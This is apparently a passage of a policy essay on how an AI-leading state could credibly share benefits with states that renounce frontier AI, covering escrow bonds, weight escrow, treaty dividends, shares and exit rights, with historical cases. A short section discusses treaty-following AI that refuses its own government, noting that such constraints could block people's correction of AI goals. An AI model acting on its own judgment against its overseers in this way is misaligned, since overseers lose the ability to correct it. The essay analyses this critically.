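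Posting a bond also reveals little about a supplier's intentions. In Patell and Guest's model, a restrained government and an aggressive one would both post a large enough bond, and both would then keep their word because breaking it would lose them more than they gained. So the renouncing state does not need to know which kind it is dealing with. But Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

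### Triggers, holders and judges

The agreement has to define a breach. It is easy to establish that a cash payment is late, but harder to establish that a model has become slower or refuses more requests than before. The American suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 lasted 18 days for one of them. If the supplier had stood to lose a bond on the first day of an interruption, it would have lost it over a dispute about safeguards. A grace period would avoid that, but a supplier could exploit it with repeated short interruptions unless the agreement also limited the total per year. Forfeiting the bond in proportion to the shortfall would discourage small cuts, which a state might otherwise tolerate one after another.

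Who receives a forfeited bond affects the parties' incentives to be honest. If the renouncing state receives it, the state is partly compensated for the breach. In the eight-year example, it would get 271 from a bond of 142 and its later income from rivalry, compared with 300 if it had never signed. But it would also have a motive to invent breaches. If the holder destroys the asset instead, nobody profits from a false accusation, but the state gets no compensation for a real breach.

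The escrow holder must be beyond the supplier's reach, which rules out many of the obvious banks. In 1979, after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, the United States froze Iran's gold at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and its deposits in foreign branches of American banks. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, much of it held in Belgium.

The Iran hostage crisis ended with one of the best documented escrows between states. The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), usually called the Algiers Accords, set the terms. The United States wanted 52 hostages back, Iran wanted its money, and neither trusted the other to deliver second. The United States moved gold, cash and securities worth $7.955 billion into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Iran then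 had to let the hostages leave. Once Algeria's government certified their departure, its central bank would order the payments: $3.667 billion to repay bank loans, $1.418 billion to stay in escrow for disputed debts, and the rest, about $2.9 billion, to Iran. The hostages flew out on 20 January 1981, a day after the declaration.

This worked partly because the trigger was a single event that anyone could see. A supplier of AI benefits has to keep delivering them for decades, so another part of the accords is more instructive.

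The accords sent thousands of claims by American companies and citizens against Iran to a new tribunal in The Hague. Each government appointed three of its nine judges, and those six chose the other three. To guarantee that Iran would pay, the parties put $1 billion of its money into a security account at a Dutch bank. Iran had to top up the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million. This obligation lasted until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award. Winners could also enforce their awards in the courts of any country.

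According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000), Iran replenished the account for many years. In November 1992 large awards reduced the balance to $253.6 million, and this time Iran did not restore it. The United States brought a case the following year. Iran replied that the account already held more than enough, because only two private claims were left, worth at most $62 million before interest. It also promised to add money if the account ever ran short.

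The judges rejected Iran's reading, reasoning that the two governments could have agreed on a guarantee that shrank as claims were settled but had chosen a fixed minimum. They found that Iran had been in breach since 1992 but declined to order it to pay, because they expected it to comply. One judge explained in a separate opinion, later put online by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (2020), that the United States had suffered no loss that could be measured in money.

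Iran did not comply, so the United States returned to court and asked the judges to suspend Iran's claims until it had paid into the escrow account. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004) records both governments' agreement that Iran had added nothing to the account since the 2000 ruling. Iran correctly pointed out that it had by then paid every award to an American claimant.

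The breach was mild, since nobody lost money through it. The money already in the account served its purpose, but the duty to add more was only a promise, and Iran stopped keeping it when it no longer saw the need. An AI bond would depend much more on such a duty, because the bond has to grow with the supplier. It would be safer to overfund the bond at the start, or to agree that part of it is forfeited automatically if a top-up is late. The judges took just over seven years to rule, although nobody disputed that the balance was below $500 million, and they attached no penalty to the breach. If the holder instead acted on a fixed date unless the judges stopped it, the party in breach would bear the consequences of delay.

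### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The best-known prepaid stock between states is a reserve of nuclear fuel, and a dispute over two Indian reactors is often cited as a reason to have one. An American company built the reactors, at Tarapur, and in 1963 the United States agreed to supply them with enriched uranium for thirty years. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, using plutonium from a different reactor. In 1978 the US Congress banned nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspection, and India refused to open all of its sites. After several years of delayed shipments, the two governments agreed in 1982 that France would supply the fuel instead.

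Washington had not planned this when it signed. It changed its policy because India had done something alarming, and India could answer that it had never agreed to inspections everywhere. A renouncing state could have the same argument with its supplier if the supplier accused it of secret AI research and cut off its model access.

Since 2019 the IAEA has owned a bank of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The bank can hold up to 90 tonnes, about enough to fill one large power reactor. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered the first $50 million in 2006, with money from the investor Warren Buffett, and governments added about $100 million. A country can buy from the bank if a disruption has cut off its fuel and it cannot get more on the market. It pays the market price in advance, and the IAEA uses the money to refill the bank. The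 agency's director general decides whether a request meets criteria that its governing board set beforehand, so the donors do not vote on each sale.

This design is sound in several respects. The IAEA owns the uranium outright, the donors have no right to take it back, and the criteria were set before anyone had a particular customer to favour or punish. But the bank is open only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. India does not, so the bank would not have helped at Tarapur. The rule makes sense for preventing the spread of weapons, but it also means that a country loses its insurance in the kind of dispute most likely to interrupt its supply. Kazakhstan is also landlocked, so the IAEA needed transit agreements with Russia and China to deliver the uranium.

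No country is known to have drawn on the uranium bank, so how it would perform under pressure is unknown. Uranium is also much easier to stockpile than AI. Fuel stored in 2019 will still run a reactor in 2040, but GPT-2, a leading language model in 2019, would already be almost worthless as a reserve. Vaccines, power equipment and spare chips keep their value longer than models do, but not as long as uranium.

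### Chad's oil account

In Chad, the government that made the promise could also change it. The World Bank agreed in 2000 to support a pipeline from Chad's southern oilfields to the coast of Cameroon. Many people feared that Chad's government would waste or steal the oil revenue, so its parliament had already passed a law on how to spend it. Oil companies would pay royalties and dividends into an account at Citibank in London. A tenth would go into a fund for future generations, and most of the rest to health, education and other priorities. The law did not cover taxes on the companies' profits or oil from later fields.

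Oil began to flow in 2003. At the end of 2005 Chad's parliament abolished the fund for future generations, added security to the list of priorities and gave the government more money to spend as it liked. The World Bank suspended its lending in January 2006, which also froze the London account. President Idriss Déby, who was fighting a rebellion, threatened to stop the oil, and the two sides reached a compromise within months. In 2008 Chad repaid its pipeline loans early, and the World Bank withdrew from the project.

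The account worked, since the bank in London did stop paying, but the arrangements around it failed. The World Bank had the most influence before construction, when the companies wanted its backing for the pipeline. By the time the oil was flowing, the companies had invested billions and Chad was in its strongest position. The account held only money on its way to Chad, so a freeze put no large reserve at risk. The World Bank's authority also came from loans that Chad could pay off with its new income.

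Like Chad, an AI supplier would become richer and less dependent on its partners after the agreement took effect. Its legislature should therefore not be able to change the escrow rules by itself, and the supplier should not be able to end the arrangement by paying off some smaller obligation. Chad also had a better excuse than most suppliers would, because it was very poor and faced an armed revolt.

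### Escrow built for AI

The simplest version is an endowment. The supplier would pay a large sum into a fund that belonged to the renouncing state but had independent trustees, and the state would live off the returns. This would be expensive. If the fund earned 4 percent, it would need about 1,040 to pay 40 a year forever, starting immediately. In the worked example, the most a supplier would give for a rival's permanent exit is 600, which would yield only about 23 a year, less than the 30 the state could have had from rivalry. A cheaper fund of about 440 could pay 40 a year for 14 years and then run out. Both sides would still be better off than under rivalry, even if the state could never rebuild, because both care much less about the distant future than about the next decade. A less patient supplier and a more patient state would find it harder to agree, and a supplier whose profits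 depend on AI it has not built may not have 440 to deposit.

Chips could serve as either a stock or a bond, depending on who may use them. Chips that a renouncing state runs on its own soil are a stock, but they would be worthless as one if the supplier could lock them remotely. A lock matters less for a bond, because the host only needs to deny the supplier the use of the chips, which it can do by cutting the power.

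Chips lose value quickly, however. If they lost a quarter of their value each year, a bond that began at 142 would be worth about 80 after two years. The supplier would have to keep sending new chips, a replenishment duty like Iran's. The supplier would also worry about the models running on those chips, because the host would have physical access to the machines containing the weights.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes hardware that might reduce both sides' fears. Each AI chip would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a small extra processor that enforced agreed rules. A supplier could then send a model to another state's chips without giving away the weights. The recipient could run the model in private but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the supplier could not take it back, so the benefit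 would last.

The chips would accept new rules only if all the participating states, or a large majority, had signed them cryptographically, so no government could quietly rewrite the deal as Chad did. A state with its own chip industry could still leave by making chips without the enclosure, but it would do so gradually, giving others time to react.

Such hardware does not exist in a form that rival governments would trust, because each would suspect the other of hiding a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a processor, with the device locking if their outputs differed, or could put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Inspectors could also test finished devices at random. If they tested one chip in a thousand, they would have about a 63 percent chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 sabotaged chips. But a thief might need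 to break into only one device to steal a powerful model, and a state that secretly found a flaw in all the devices could free itself from the rules while blocking any repair.

Model weights could also go into escrow directly. The supplier would encrypt a copy and store it in several countries. Cryptographers can split the key into, say, five shares so that any three unlock the file and any two reveal nothing about the key. Five states could each keep a share and release it if the supplier stopped providing access.

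The number of shares required to open the file is a compromise between reliable release and the risk of a leak. Suppose that each of five holders has an 80 percent chance of releasing its share after a breach, and a 10 percent chance of leaking it when there has been no breach. If all five shares are required, the renouncing state gets the file only 33 percent of the time. If one share is enough, the chance of a leak is 41 percent. If three are required, the state gets the file about 94 percent of the time, and the chance of a leak is under 1 percent. The calculation assumes that the holders act independently, which is optimistic, because a leading AI power could put pressure on all five at once.

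Aarne and Petrie consider a rule under which chips would not run a new model until its developer had shared it with certain other states. They think this would be hard to build without a trusted third-party escrow agent. They also think states are more likely to rely on ordinary diplomatic enforcement, perhaps with a fair price for the model. The agent would also have to test the deposited model before sealing it, since an encrypted file could contain anything.

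Releasing the weights might be more dangerous than the breach it punished. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the holders would have good reason to withhold their shares, and a supplier that expected this would not fear a release. The threat is more believable if the weights can go only to secured chips in the renouncing state. The state needs those chips before any breach, because the supplier would be unlikely to sell them afterwards. The supplier would also have to deposit each new model when it came out. The agreement could require the previous model's release after one missed deposit, while that model was still useful.

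## Dividends fixed by treaty and ownership shares

Most of the money in an AI bargain would come from future profits, which a supplier cannot place in escrow. It can, however, promise a share of them in a form that is hard to undo. One such form is a treaty-locked dividend, a payment or share of revenue that a treaty fixes in advance so that nobody has to decide each year whether to pay it. A supplier could also give or sell renouncing states part ownership of the laboratory.

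In the worked example, a supplier gains 14.2 a year by stopping a payment of 40 to a state that needs eight years to restart its frontier AI program. A treaty or ownership share is strong enough to protect the payment if overriding it would cost the supplier more than 14.2 a year in lawsuits, lost investment and trouble at home.

### What makes a dividend locked

With an ordinary pledge of aid, a government announces a figure and then has to find the money in each year's budget. If its officials do nothing, no money moves. With a locked dividend, the money moves unless somebody acts to stop it. That takes four things:

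- A stated share of a defined quantity, for example 3 percent of all revenue from models trained above a certain size.
- Automatic payment, in which a bank or tax office passes on the money before it reaches the supplier's general budget.
- A named payer, such as the laboratory or the host state's treasury, rather than "the parties".
- A court or arbitrator that the renouncing state can turn to without asking the supplier's permission again.

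Assessed contributions, the set shares of an international body's costs that its members owe, have some of these features, but each member still has to decide to pay. The European Union's customs revenue comes closer. National customs officers collect the duties, and their governments keep a quarter to cover the cost of collection and pass the rest to the EU.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) requires a coastal state to pay a dividend to other parties if it extracts oil from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles out. Payments start in the sixth year of production at 1 percent of its value or volume, and rise by one percentage point a year until they reach 7 percent. Production is harder to disguise than profit. But hardly anyone has produced oil that far out, and no country is known to have paid, so the clause is untested.

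### Ways to shrink a dividend without stopping it

Suppose a treaty gives a state 5 percent of a laboratory's profit. If the laboratory has revenue of 1,000 and costs of 600, the state gets 20. If the laboratory then starts buying its computing from a sister company that charges 300 more, its profit falls to 100 and the dividend to 5, although the two companies together earn the same as before. Film studios are known for this sort of accounting. Paramount maintained that *Coming to America*, which took about $288 million at the box office, had made no net profit and that it therefore owed nothing to a writer with a share of the net.

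Each way of defining the dividend has its own weakness.

| What the dividend is based on | How the supplier can shrink it |
|---|---|
| A fixed sum | Wait, while inflation and growth make it trivial |
| Profit | Inflate costs, or book the profit in another company |
| Revenue | Give the product away at home, or bundle it with something outside the treaty |
| National income | Hard to shrink, but the supplier's own statisticians measure it |

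A share of revenue may be the most deceptive of these. If a government used the laboratory's best models in its ministries and arms factories, and let domestic firms buy them at cost, the laboratory might report very little revenue. The gains would appear elsewhere, as cheaper medicines or better weapons. A share of national income would capture much of these gains, but a supplier would be far more reluctant to agree to one.

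The supplier can also pay late. At the discount factor of 0.9 used in the worked example, paying every instalment a year late without interest costs the recipient as much as a 10 percent cut. Late payment is easier to excuse than a cut because each instalment eventually arrives.

Good drafting can deal with a lot of this. The treaty could set a minimum payment that rises with prices, impose punitive interest on arrears, and let an arbitrator look through transactions between related companies. These terms won't help if the supplier can amend the treaty.

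### What treaty law can enforce

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* contains the basic rules. A state must perform its treaties in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

By default, an amendment to a treaty does not bind a party that rejects it. But a treaty can let a majority amend it for every party, and the treaties of large international organisations often do, since these organisations could hardly function if every change needed everyone's consent. A state that gives up frontier AI should therefore want its dividend exempted from majority amendment.

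Under the *Vienna Convention*, a treaty can give rights to states that are not parties to it, such as the countries "in good standing" in Forethought's plan. But the parties can later revoke those rights unless they clearly intended that doing so would require the outside state's consent. Forethought's draft has no wording to that effect and its terms are expressly interim, but adding a sentence that requires consent could fix this.

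If the supplier stops paying, the convention lets an affected state suspend the treaty between itself and the supplier, provided the breach is "material", meaning that it amounts to repudiating the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. A supplier might argue that the purpose of an AI treaty is safety and that the money is secondary, so the treaty should describe the dividend as essential. Even then, the state gains only permission to restart its programme, which is worth little if restarting would take ten years. The supplier can also use the rule to suspend the dividend, by accusing the state of secret research.

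The supplier's weakest legal argument is probably that circumstances have changed, for example because AI has made the dividend a thousand times larger than anyone expected. The convention allows a state to withdraw over a fundamental change only if the parties did not foresee it and it radically transforms what they still have to do. Parties to a treaty about transformative AI would struggle to argue that they did not foresee such a change. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) rejected a similar argument in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams.

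The larger difficulty is finding a court that can hear the dispute. The convention's own procedure for ordinary disputes begins with notice, allows a year for negotiation after an objection, and ends in non-binding conciliation. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented. States can give that consent in advance in a treaty, but a government may withdraw it. In 2005 the United States left a protocol that let the ICJ hear disputes about foreign prisoners, after losing a case Mexico had brought under it.

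A recipient that wins its case still has to collect the money. State immunity generally protects a government's property from seizure by foreign courts unless the property is in commercial use. This protects embassies, warships and usually central bank reserves. Former shareholders of the oil company Yukos won $50 billion from Russia in an arbitration in 2014 and were still trying to collect more than a decade later. It is worth insisting that the supplier waive its immunity in the treaty, but unless the supplier has also posted a bond, the recipient still has to find assets in a country willing to seize them.

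### When Congress changes its mind

American law matters because the supplier in most plans is the United States or a project that it dominates. Ratified treaties and acts of Congress are both part of "the supreme Law of the Land". When the two seem to conflict, judges try to read them as consistent, according to an essay by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the American federal courts. If that is impossible, they generally apply whichever came later, which in practice is nearly always the statute.

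An 1880 treaty with China allowed Chinese labourers already in the United States to come and go freely. Congress then created certificates to prove a labourer's right to return, and in 1888 it cancelled them all. The Supreme Court upheld the law against a man who had left with a valid certificate and returned to find it void. In an earlier case about immigration fees, the court had said that a treaty depends on "the interest and the honor of the governments" that made it. The United States may still be in breach of international law when Congress overrides a treaty, but its courts regard that as a matter for diplomats.

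A dividend promised by treaty would also need Congress to act. Only Congress can appropriate money, so American courts treat a treaty that requires public spending as not self-executing, meaning that it has no force in court until Congress passes a law to carry it out. The Supreme Court took a similar view of ICJ judgments in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), which grew out of Mexico's case, when it held that an ICJ judgment did not by itself bind a Texas court.

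Congress can make a stronger promise, as it did in 1986 when it approved compacts with the Marshall Islands and Micronesia and pledged the full faith and credit of the United States to the payments. In return, the United States got, among other things, the right to keep other countries' armed forces out of the islands. A later Congress could repeal such a pledge, but doing so would look much like defaulting on government debt. A law of this type would make an AI dividend more credible than a more emphatic treaty would.

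### Owning part of the supplier

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes relying on property law instead. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, open to investors worldwide and with strong assurances against expropriation. Bostrom is not sure of the model and presents it as an option to compare with others. He does not ask any state to give anything up, but a state that gave up frontier AI could accept shares in return.

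His fullest version has a single company, listed on a stock exchange and based in the United States. Foreign governments, including rivals such as China, can buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The United States promises not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it, or force foreigners to sell. Some of the company's data centres are abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke these promises. Another possibility is to give a group of countries cryptographic keys and build the data centres to run only while enough of those countries keep sending a signal.

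Bostrom thinks American property rights are more reliable than American treaties. The Fifth Amendment requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreign owners can sue. He contrasts these protections with the wartime agreements in which Roosevelt promised Churchill full cooperation on atomic energy after the war. In 1946, after the bomb had worked, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from technology it had helped develop. Britain then had to build its own bomb at great expense. This is an uncomfortably close precedent for an AI project, although the agreements were secret and the Senate never ratified them.

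The political argument for shares is at least as important. Stopping foreign aid hurts foreigners, who cannot vote in the donor country's elections. If a renouncing state holds the same shares as American pension funds and wealthy families, a government that seizes the company also hurts those American investors, who can respond with lawsuits and campaign donations. Bostrom compares this with multinationals that take on prominent local families as co-investors when building in countries with unreliable courts.

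The protection works only while foreigners' shares are hard to separate from everyone else's. An American senator has no need to defend a pension fund if a new law affects only shares that foreign governments own. Bostrom's design includes several classes of share and might reserve those with more votes for citizens of countries that accept certain AI rules. This weakens the protection somewhat, so a state that gives up frontier AI would be better off with ordinary shares.

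### Weighted votes in an Intelsat-style project

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" also uses ownership, but the main owners would be governments rather than private investors, and votes would be allocated by equity. According to Bostrom, the United States dominated the original Intelsat at first, but other countries gained more influence over time. Intelsat also had a second chamber where each country had one vote.

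In Forethought's draft treaty, the United States gets 52 percent of the equity and the eight other founding members share 15 percent. Another 10 percent goes to all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. Later members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, but companies get no votes.

A renouncing state that does not invest would receive modest sums. If 150 countries with a combined population of 6 billion were in good standing, a country of 10 million people would have about 0.04 percent of the equity. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion and paid all of it out, that country would receive about $417 million, or $42 a person.

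However, the draft does not require the project to pay out its profits. Major decisions, including deploying a model and amending the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes, but distributing profits is not listed as one of them. The United States could therefore use its 52 percent of the votes to reinvest everything. An ordinary shareholder whose company pays no dividend can sell the shares, but a state might not be allowed to sell a stake that it holds because of its good standing.

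The two-thirds rule offers less protection than it seems to. If all the equity carried votes, the founders together would have 67 percent of the vote, just enough to amend the treaty or decide that a country was no longer in good standing. Assuming the smaller founders had equal stakes, any one of them could block these decisions unless a later member supplied the missing votes. But the draft does not specify whether unsold equity counts. If it does not, the United States would begin with 52 of 77 points, or 67.5 percent, and could make these decisions alone until other countries had bought slightly more than one further point. Forethought's summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, which is a better rule, but the treaty text omits this requirement.

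The plan also has physical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member could switch them off. In a footnote, Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept this, and suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. In both versions only the founders control the safeguards, so any other country would have to rely on a founder such as South Korea or the Netherlands to risk a crisis to protect that country's dividend.

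### How owners can lose out

Outright expropriation is the most dramatic danger. American arms makers have mostly avoided it by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in many political districts. Bostrom accepts that an AGI company may be more exposed, because it would be enormously profitable, would employ few people for its size, and might be blamed for mass unemployment.

A government that wants to stop payments to a foreign state has easier methods. It can freeze the shares, as the United States has frozen Iranian and Russian assets. American courts generally do not treat a freeze as a taking, so they order no compensation. The government can also raise taxes. In a reply to readers, Bostrom accepts that a host could redistribute a good deal through taxation and objects only when rates approach 100 percent, which would let the host legally take most of a foreign owner's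 return.

Congress came close to doing a smaller version of this in 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill with a section that would have raised taxes on investors, including governments, from countries whose own taxes the US government considered unfair. It would have overridden lower rates in existing tax treaties. Congress dropped the section weeks later, after the other G7 countries made concessions.

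Dilution, in which a company reduces the value of a state's stake by selling new shares cheaply to others, is even less visible. Suppose a state holds 10 of a company's 100 shares, each worth 1. The company issues another 100 shares to friendly buyers at half price. The company is now worth 150 and each share is worth 0.75, so the state still has 10 shares but its stake has lost a quarter of its value. Minority owners can ask for the right to buy new shares on the same terms, but AI companies need so much capital that a poor state could not afford to buy enough to maintain its percentage.

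A foreign state's voting power can shrink even more than the value of its shares. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others a thousand. If founders held 1 percent of the company in thousand-vote shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, a state that owned a fifth of the company would have less than 2 percent of the votes.

Export controls could also limit what a foreign shareholder gains, because shares give it a claim on a company's profits but not on its products. The host state could forbid the company to sell its best models abroad, and the foreign owner would still receive dividends but could not use the technology. In the terms of this debate, shares are therefore benefit-sharing and only slightly power-sharing. Bostrom expects that the possibility of export controls might lead a country like China to continue its own programme even if it owned a large stake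 and trusted the United States to respect it.

All of these dangers come from the host state, and spreading a company's assets among several countries reduces them only if those countries would resist the host state. Shares still protect better than a promise of aid against a supplier that has merely become less generous, because an indifferent government will let an aid programme lapse but won't act to stop a dividend.

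### AI systems that follow treaties

Some researchers have suggested building treaty-following AI, which would refuse to help its own government violate a treaty, much as current models refuse to help with certain crimes. If such systems ran a supplier's accounts, they might refuse to hide revenue in a sister company.

Patell and Guest discuss a similar idea, in which a developer writes respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that describes how its model should behave. They think this would be a useful signal but far from a guarantee. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and the supplier could cheaply retrain a model to remove the constraint. Other states would have to check that the known systems behave as promised and that no secret ones exist. Each generation of AI would also have to pass the constraint on to its successor, which could be dangerous because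 people may need to correct an AI's goals.

An AI system that follows the treaty could refuse to help attack another country, but a finance minister can withhold dividends without its help. For dividends, such a system would be most useful as an auditor, especially if the recipients had tested it themselves, because hiding profits would then take more people and more effort.

### The Robinson treaties

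In September 1850 the Anishinaabe peoples north of Lake Huron and Lake Superior ceded a vast territory to the British Crown in the two Robinson treaties. In return they got an initial payment, reserves, hunting and fishing rights, and a perpetual annuity. The government would raise the annuity if the land produced enough for it to do so "without incurring loss". The limit was the equivalent of $4 a person, "or such further sum as Her Majesty may be graciously pleased to order".

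The annuity began at under $2 per person and rose to $4 in 1875. It stayed at $4 for nearly a century and a half, while the territory produced timber, nickel and other minerals worth enormous sums. At 2 percent inflation, $4 loses about 95 percent of its value over that time. From 1927 to 1951, the Anishinaabe also could not easily go to court, because Canadian law forbade raising money for such claims without official permission.

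The Superior nations sued in 2001 and the Huron nations in 2014. In *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Crown had dishonourably breached the treaties. The Crown had some discretion over increases above $4, but it had failed in its duty to consider them diligently from time to time. By then the Huron nations had settled their past claims for C$10 billion. The court gave the Crown six months to set compensation for the Superior nations, which judges could then review.

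The lock preserved a legal right for 174 years, long after the people who held it had lost any power to take back the land. Canada's constitution, which has protected treaty rights since 1982, and its courts, which could give orders to its governments, helped a great deal. The lock failed to keep payments in line with the land's value because nobody independent measured that value and the Crown had no deadline for reviewing it. Forethought's promise of a "fair share" of newly valuable resources is vaguer than the Robinson clause, and states relying on it would have no court that could give orders to the supplier.

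### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a Permanent Fund, whose principal the legislature cannot spend. Since 1982 the state has paid a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings to nearly every resident. An ordinary law set the total payout at roughly half of the fund's average earnings over five years.

Oil prices collapsed in 2014, and Alaska ran a deficit of several billion dollars. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled for Walker. It held that the constitution protected the fund's principal but did not dedicate the earnings, so the dividend had to compete for money each year with schools and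 police. Since then the legislature has set the amount annually, generally well below what the old formula would give. In 2025 it was $1,000.

Alaska's constitution protected the fund, which survived the crisis and is worth tens of billions of dollars. The dividend formula was only a statute, and the government stopped following it the first time it badly needed the money, even though almost every voter in the state was a beneficiary. Those voters are probably why Alaska still pays a dividend at all. Citizens of a renouncing state would have no vote in the supplier's elections, so they should expect less protection from politics than Alaskans had and would need more from the constitution or its equivalent.

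### Iran's share in Eurodif

Eurodif was a multinational company that enriched uranium at Tricastin in southern France. When Sweden pulled out in the mid-1970s, Iran took over its 10 percent stake, which it held through a joint company with France. The shah's government also lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion to help build the plant. In exchange, Iran could buy a tenth of the plant's output to fuel the reactors it was planning.

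The plant opened in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. The new government cancelled most of the shah's nuclear programme, stopped making the payments it owed under its contract and asked for its loan back. Eurodif claimed damages, and French courts froze the repayments as security. In 1984, France's highest civil court ruled that state immunity did not protect such money from seizure, because it belonged to the same commercial venture as the claim. When Iran later asked for enriched uranium, France refused, saying that the contract had lapsed. France repaid the loan in stages, under a final settlement in 1991. Iran remained a shareholder but never received any enriched uranium from the plant, which closed in 2012.

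Iran's ownership survived a revolution, a hostage crisis and years of hostility, and Iran eventually got its loan back. But owning part of the company did not by itself entitle Iran to enriched uranium. Delivery depended on a separate contract and the French government's consent, and the plant was on French soil. From 2007, European sanctions on Iran's atomic energy agency also obstructed its dividend payments. Iran had broken the contract first, so this is not a clear case of a supplier cheating a faithful partner. Still, Iranian officials have cited Eurodif for years as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

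## Exit rights and the ability to restart

A state that doubts the supplier's promises can also try to keep the ability to return to frontier AI. This requires an exit right, meaning an agreed right to leave the treaty and resume what it gave up, on stated grounds and after a stated notice period. It also requires the people, chips and know-how to restart.

The worked example shows why a state needs both. Its formula for the largest lasting payment, 60 × d^T, assumes that nobody stops the state from rebuilding during the restart time T. If sanctions, sabotage or an attack might end the attempt, and the state has only a chance q of completing it, the largest lasting payment is

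b = q × 60 × d^T.

The practical ability to restart shortens the restart time, T, and a legal right to restart raises q because it makes it harder for other states to portray the restart as aggression. With a restart time of three years and a discount factor of 0.9, a payment of 40 lasts only if q is at least 91 percent. With a restart time of eight years, even a q of 100 percent supports a payment of only 25.8, which is less than the 30 the state could have had from rivalry.

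### The right to leave

Article X of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and describe the events. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace most of the wording to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground and under water. The NPT's drafters added the description of the events and the notice to the Security Council, which gives the Council time to react.

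Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who had helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, argue that the right to withdraw is qualified. The legal scholar Joyner (2012) places the NPT among treaties that let a party end its obligations unilaterally. The difference matters less than it seems, because the departing state judges its own reasons and other governments then decide how to respond. A working paper for the NPT's 2010 review conference accepts that withdrawal is a sovereign right but warns that it could threaten international peace and security. If the Security Council found such a threat, it could impose sanctions or authorise force.

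North Korea first gave notice that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 March 1993. It cited American and South Korean military exercises and the IAEA's demand for special inspections, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2011). It suspended the notice that June, one day before the notice period ended. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993.

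Many governments rejected that argument, and chairs of NPT meetings have avoided the question by holding North Korea's nameplate themselves. The legal dispute made little practical difference because North Korea still had its frozen reactor and about 8,000 spent fuel rods from which it could extract plutonium. The Security Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme only after the first bomb test, almost four years later.

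Ukraine had a better legal case for leaving the NPT but lacked the means to act on it. When its parliament approved joining the treaty in November 1994, it declared that it would regard a nuclear power's use of force against Ukraine's territory as an extraordinary event. Russia's seizure of Crimea fitted that description. But Ukraine had no plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and it depended on Western governments that would have opposed its withdrawal.

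Some Iranian politicians now cite missing benefits as a reason to leave the NPT. Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* reports that the lawmakers' statement invoked Article X on four grounds, including that Iran had not received the civilian benefits promised in Article IV and that its nuclear sites had been attacked. Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026) says that lawmakers had registered withdrawal bills by late November, but the head of parliament's security committee said the country's leadership had to make the decision.

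Just as an AI treaty should describe the dividend as essential, it should list non-delivery of benefits as an extraordinary event.

### MIRI's terms for leavers

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues copies the NPT's language about extraordinary events, but leaving it would be much harder than leaving the NPT. The agreement has no end date, and a state must give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that year, the state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must permanently disable its chipmaking equipment and every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or place them under control approved by the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China.

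A state that has left remains subject to "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft treats them as a last resort, requires a public explanation and rules out annexation or regime change. The remaining parties agree not to regard actions that meet these conditions as aggression.

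A state that left would therefore have less than it had as a member, since members can keep their chips and run existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that if existing chips and the chip supply chain were decommissioned, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. In the worked example, a ten-year restart time supports a payment of only 20.9, and the threat of military strikes would reduce that payment further.

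Scher and colleagues included the obstacles deliberately because they worry that if one country left to race for superintelligence, others would follow. They acknowledge that their terms go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. They also describe stronger barriers that they left out of the draft, such as kill switches that the United States and China could use to permanently shut down each other's clusters.

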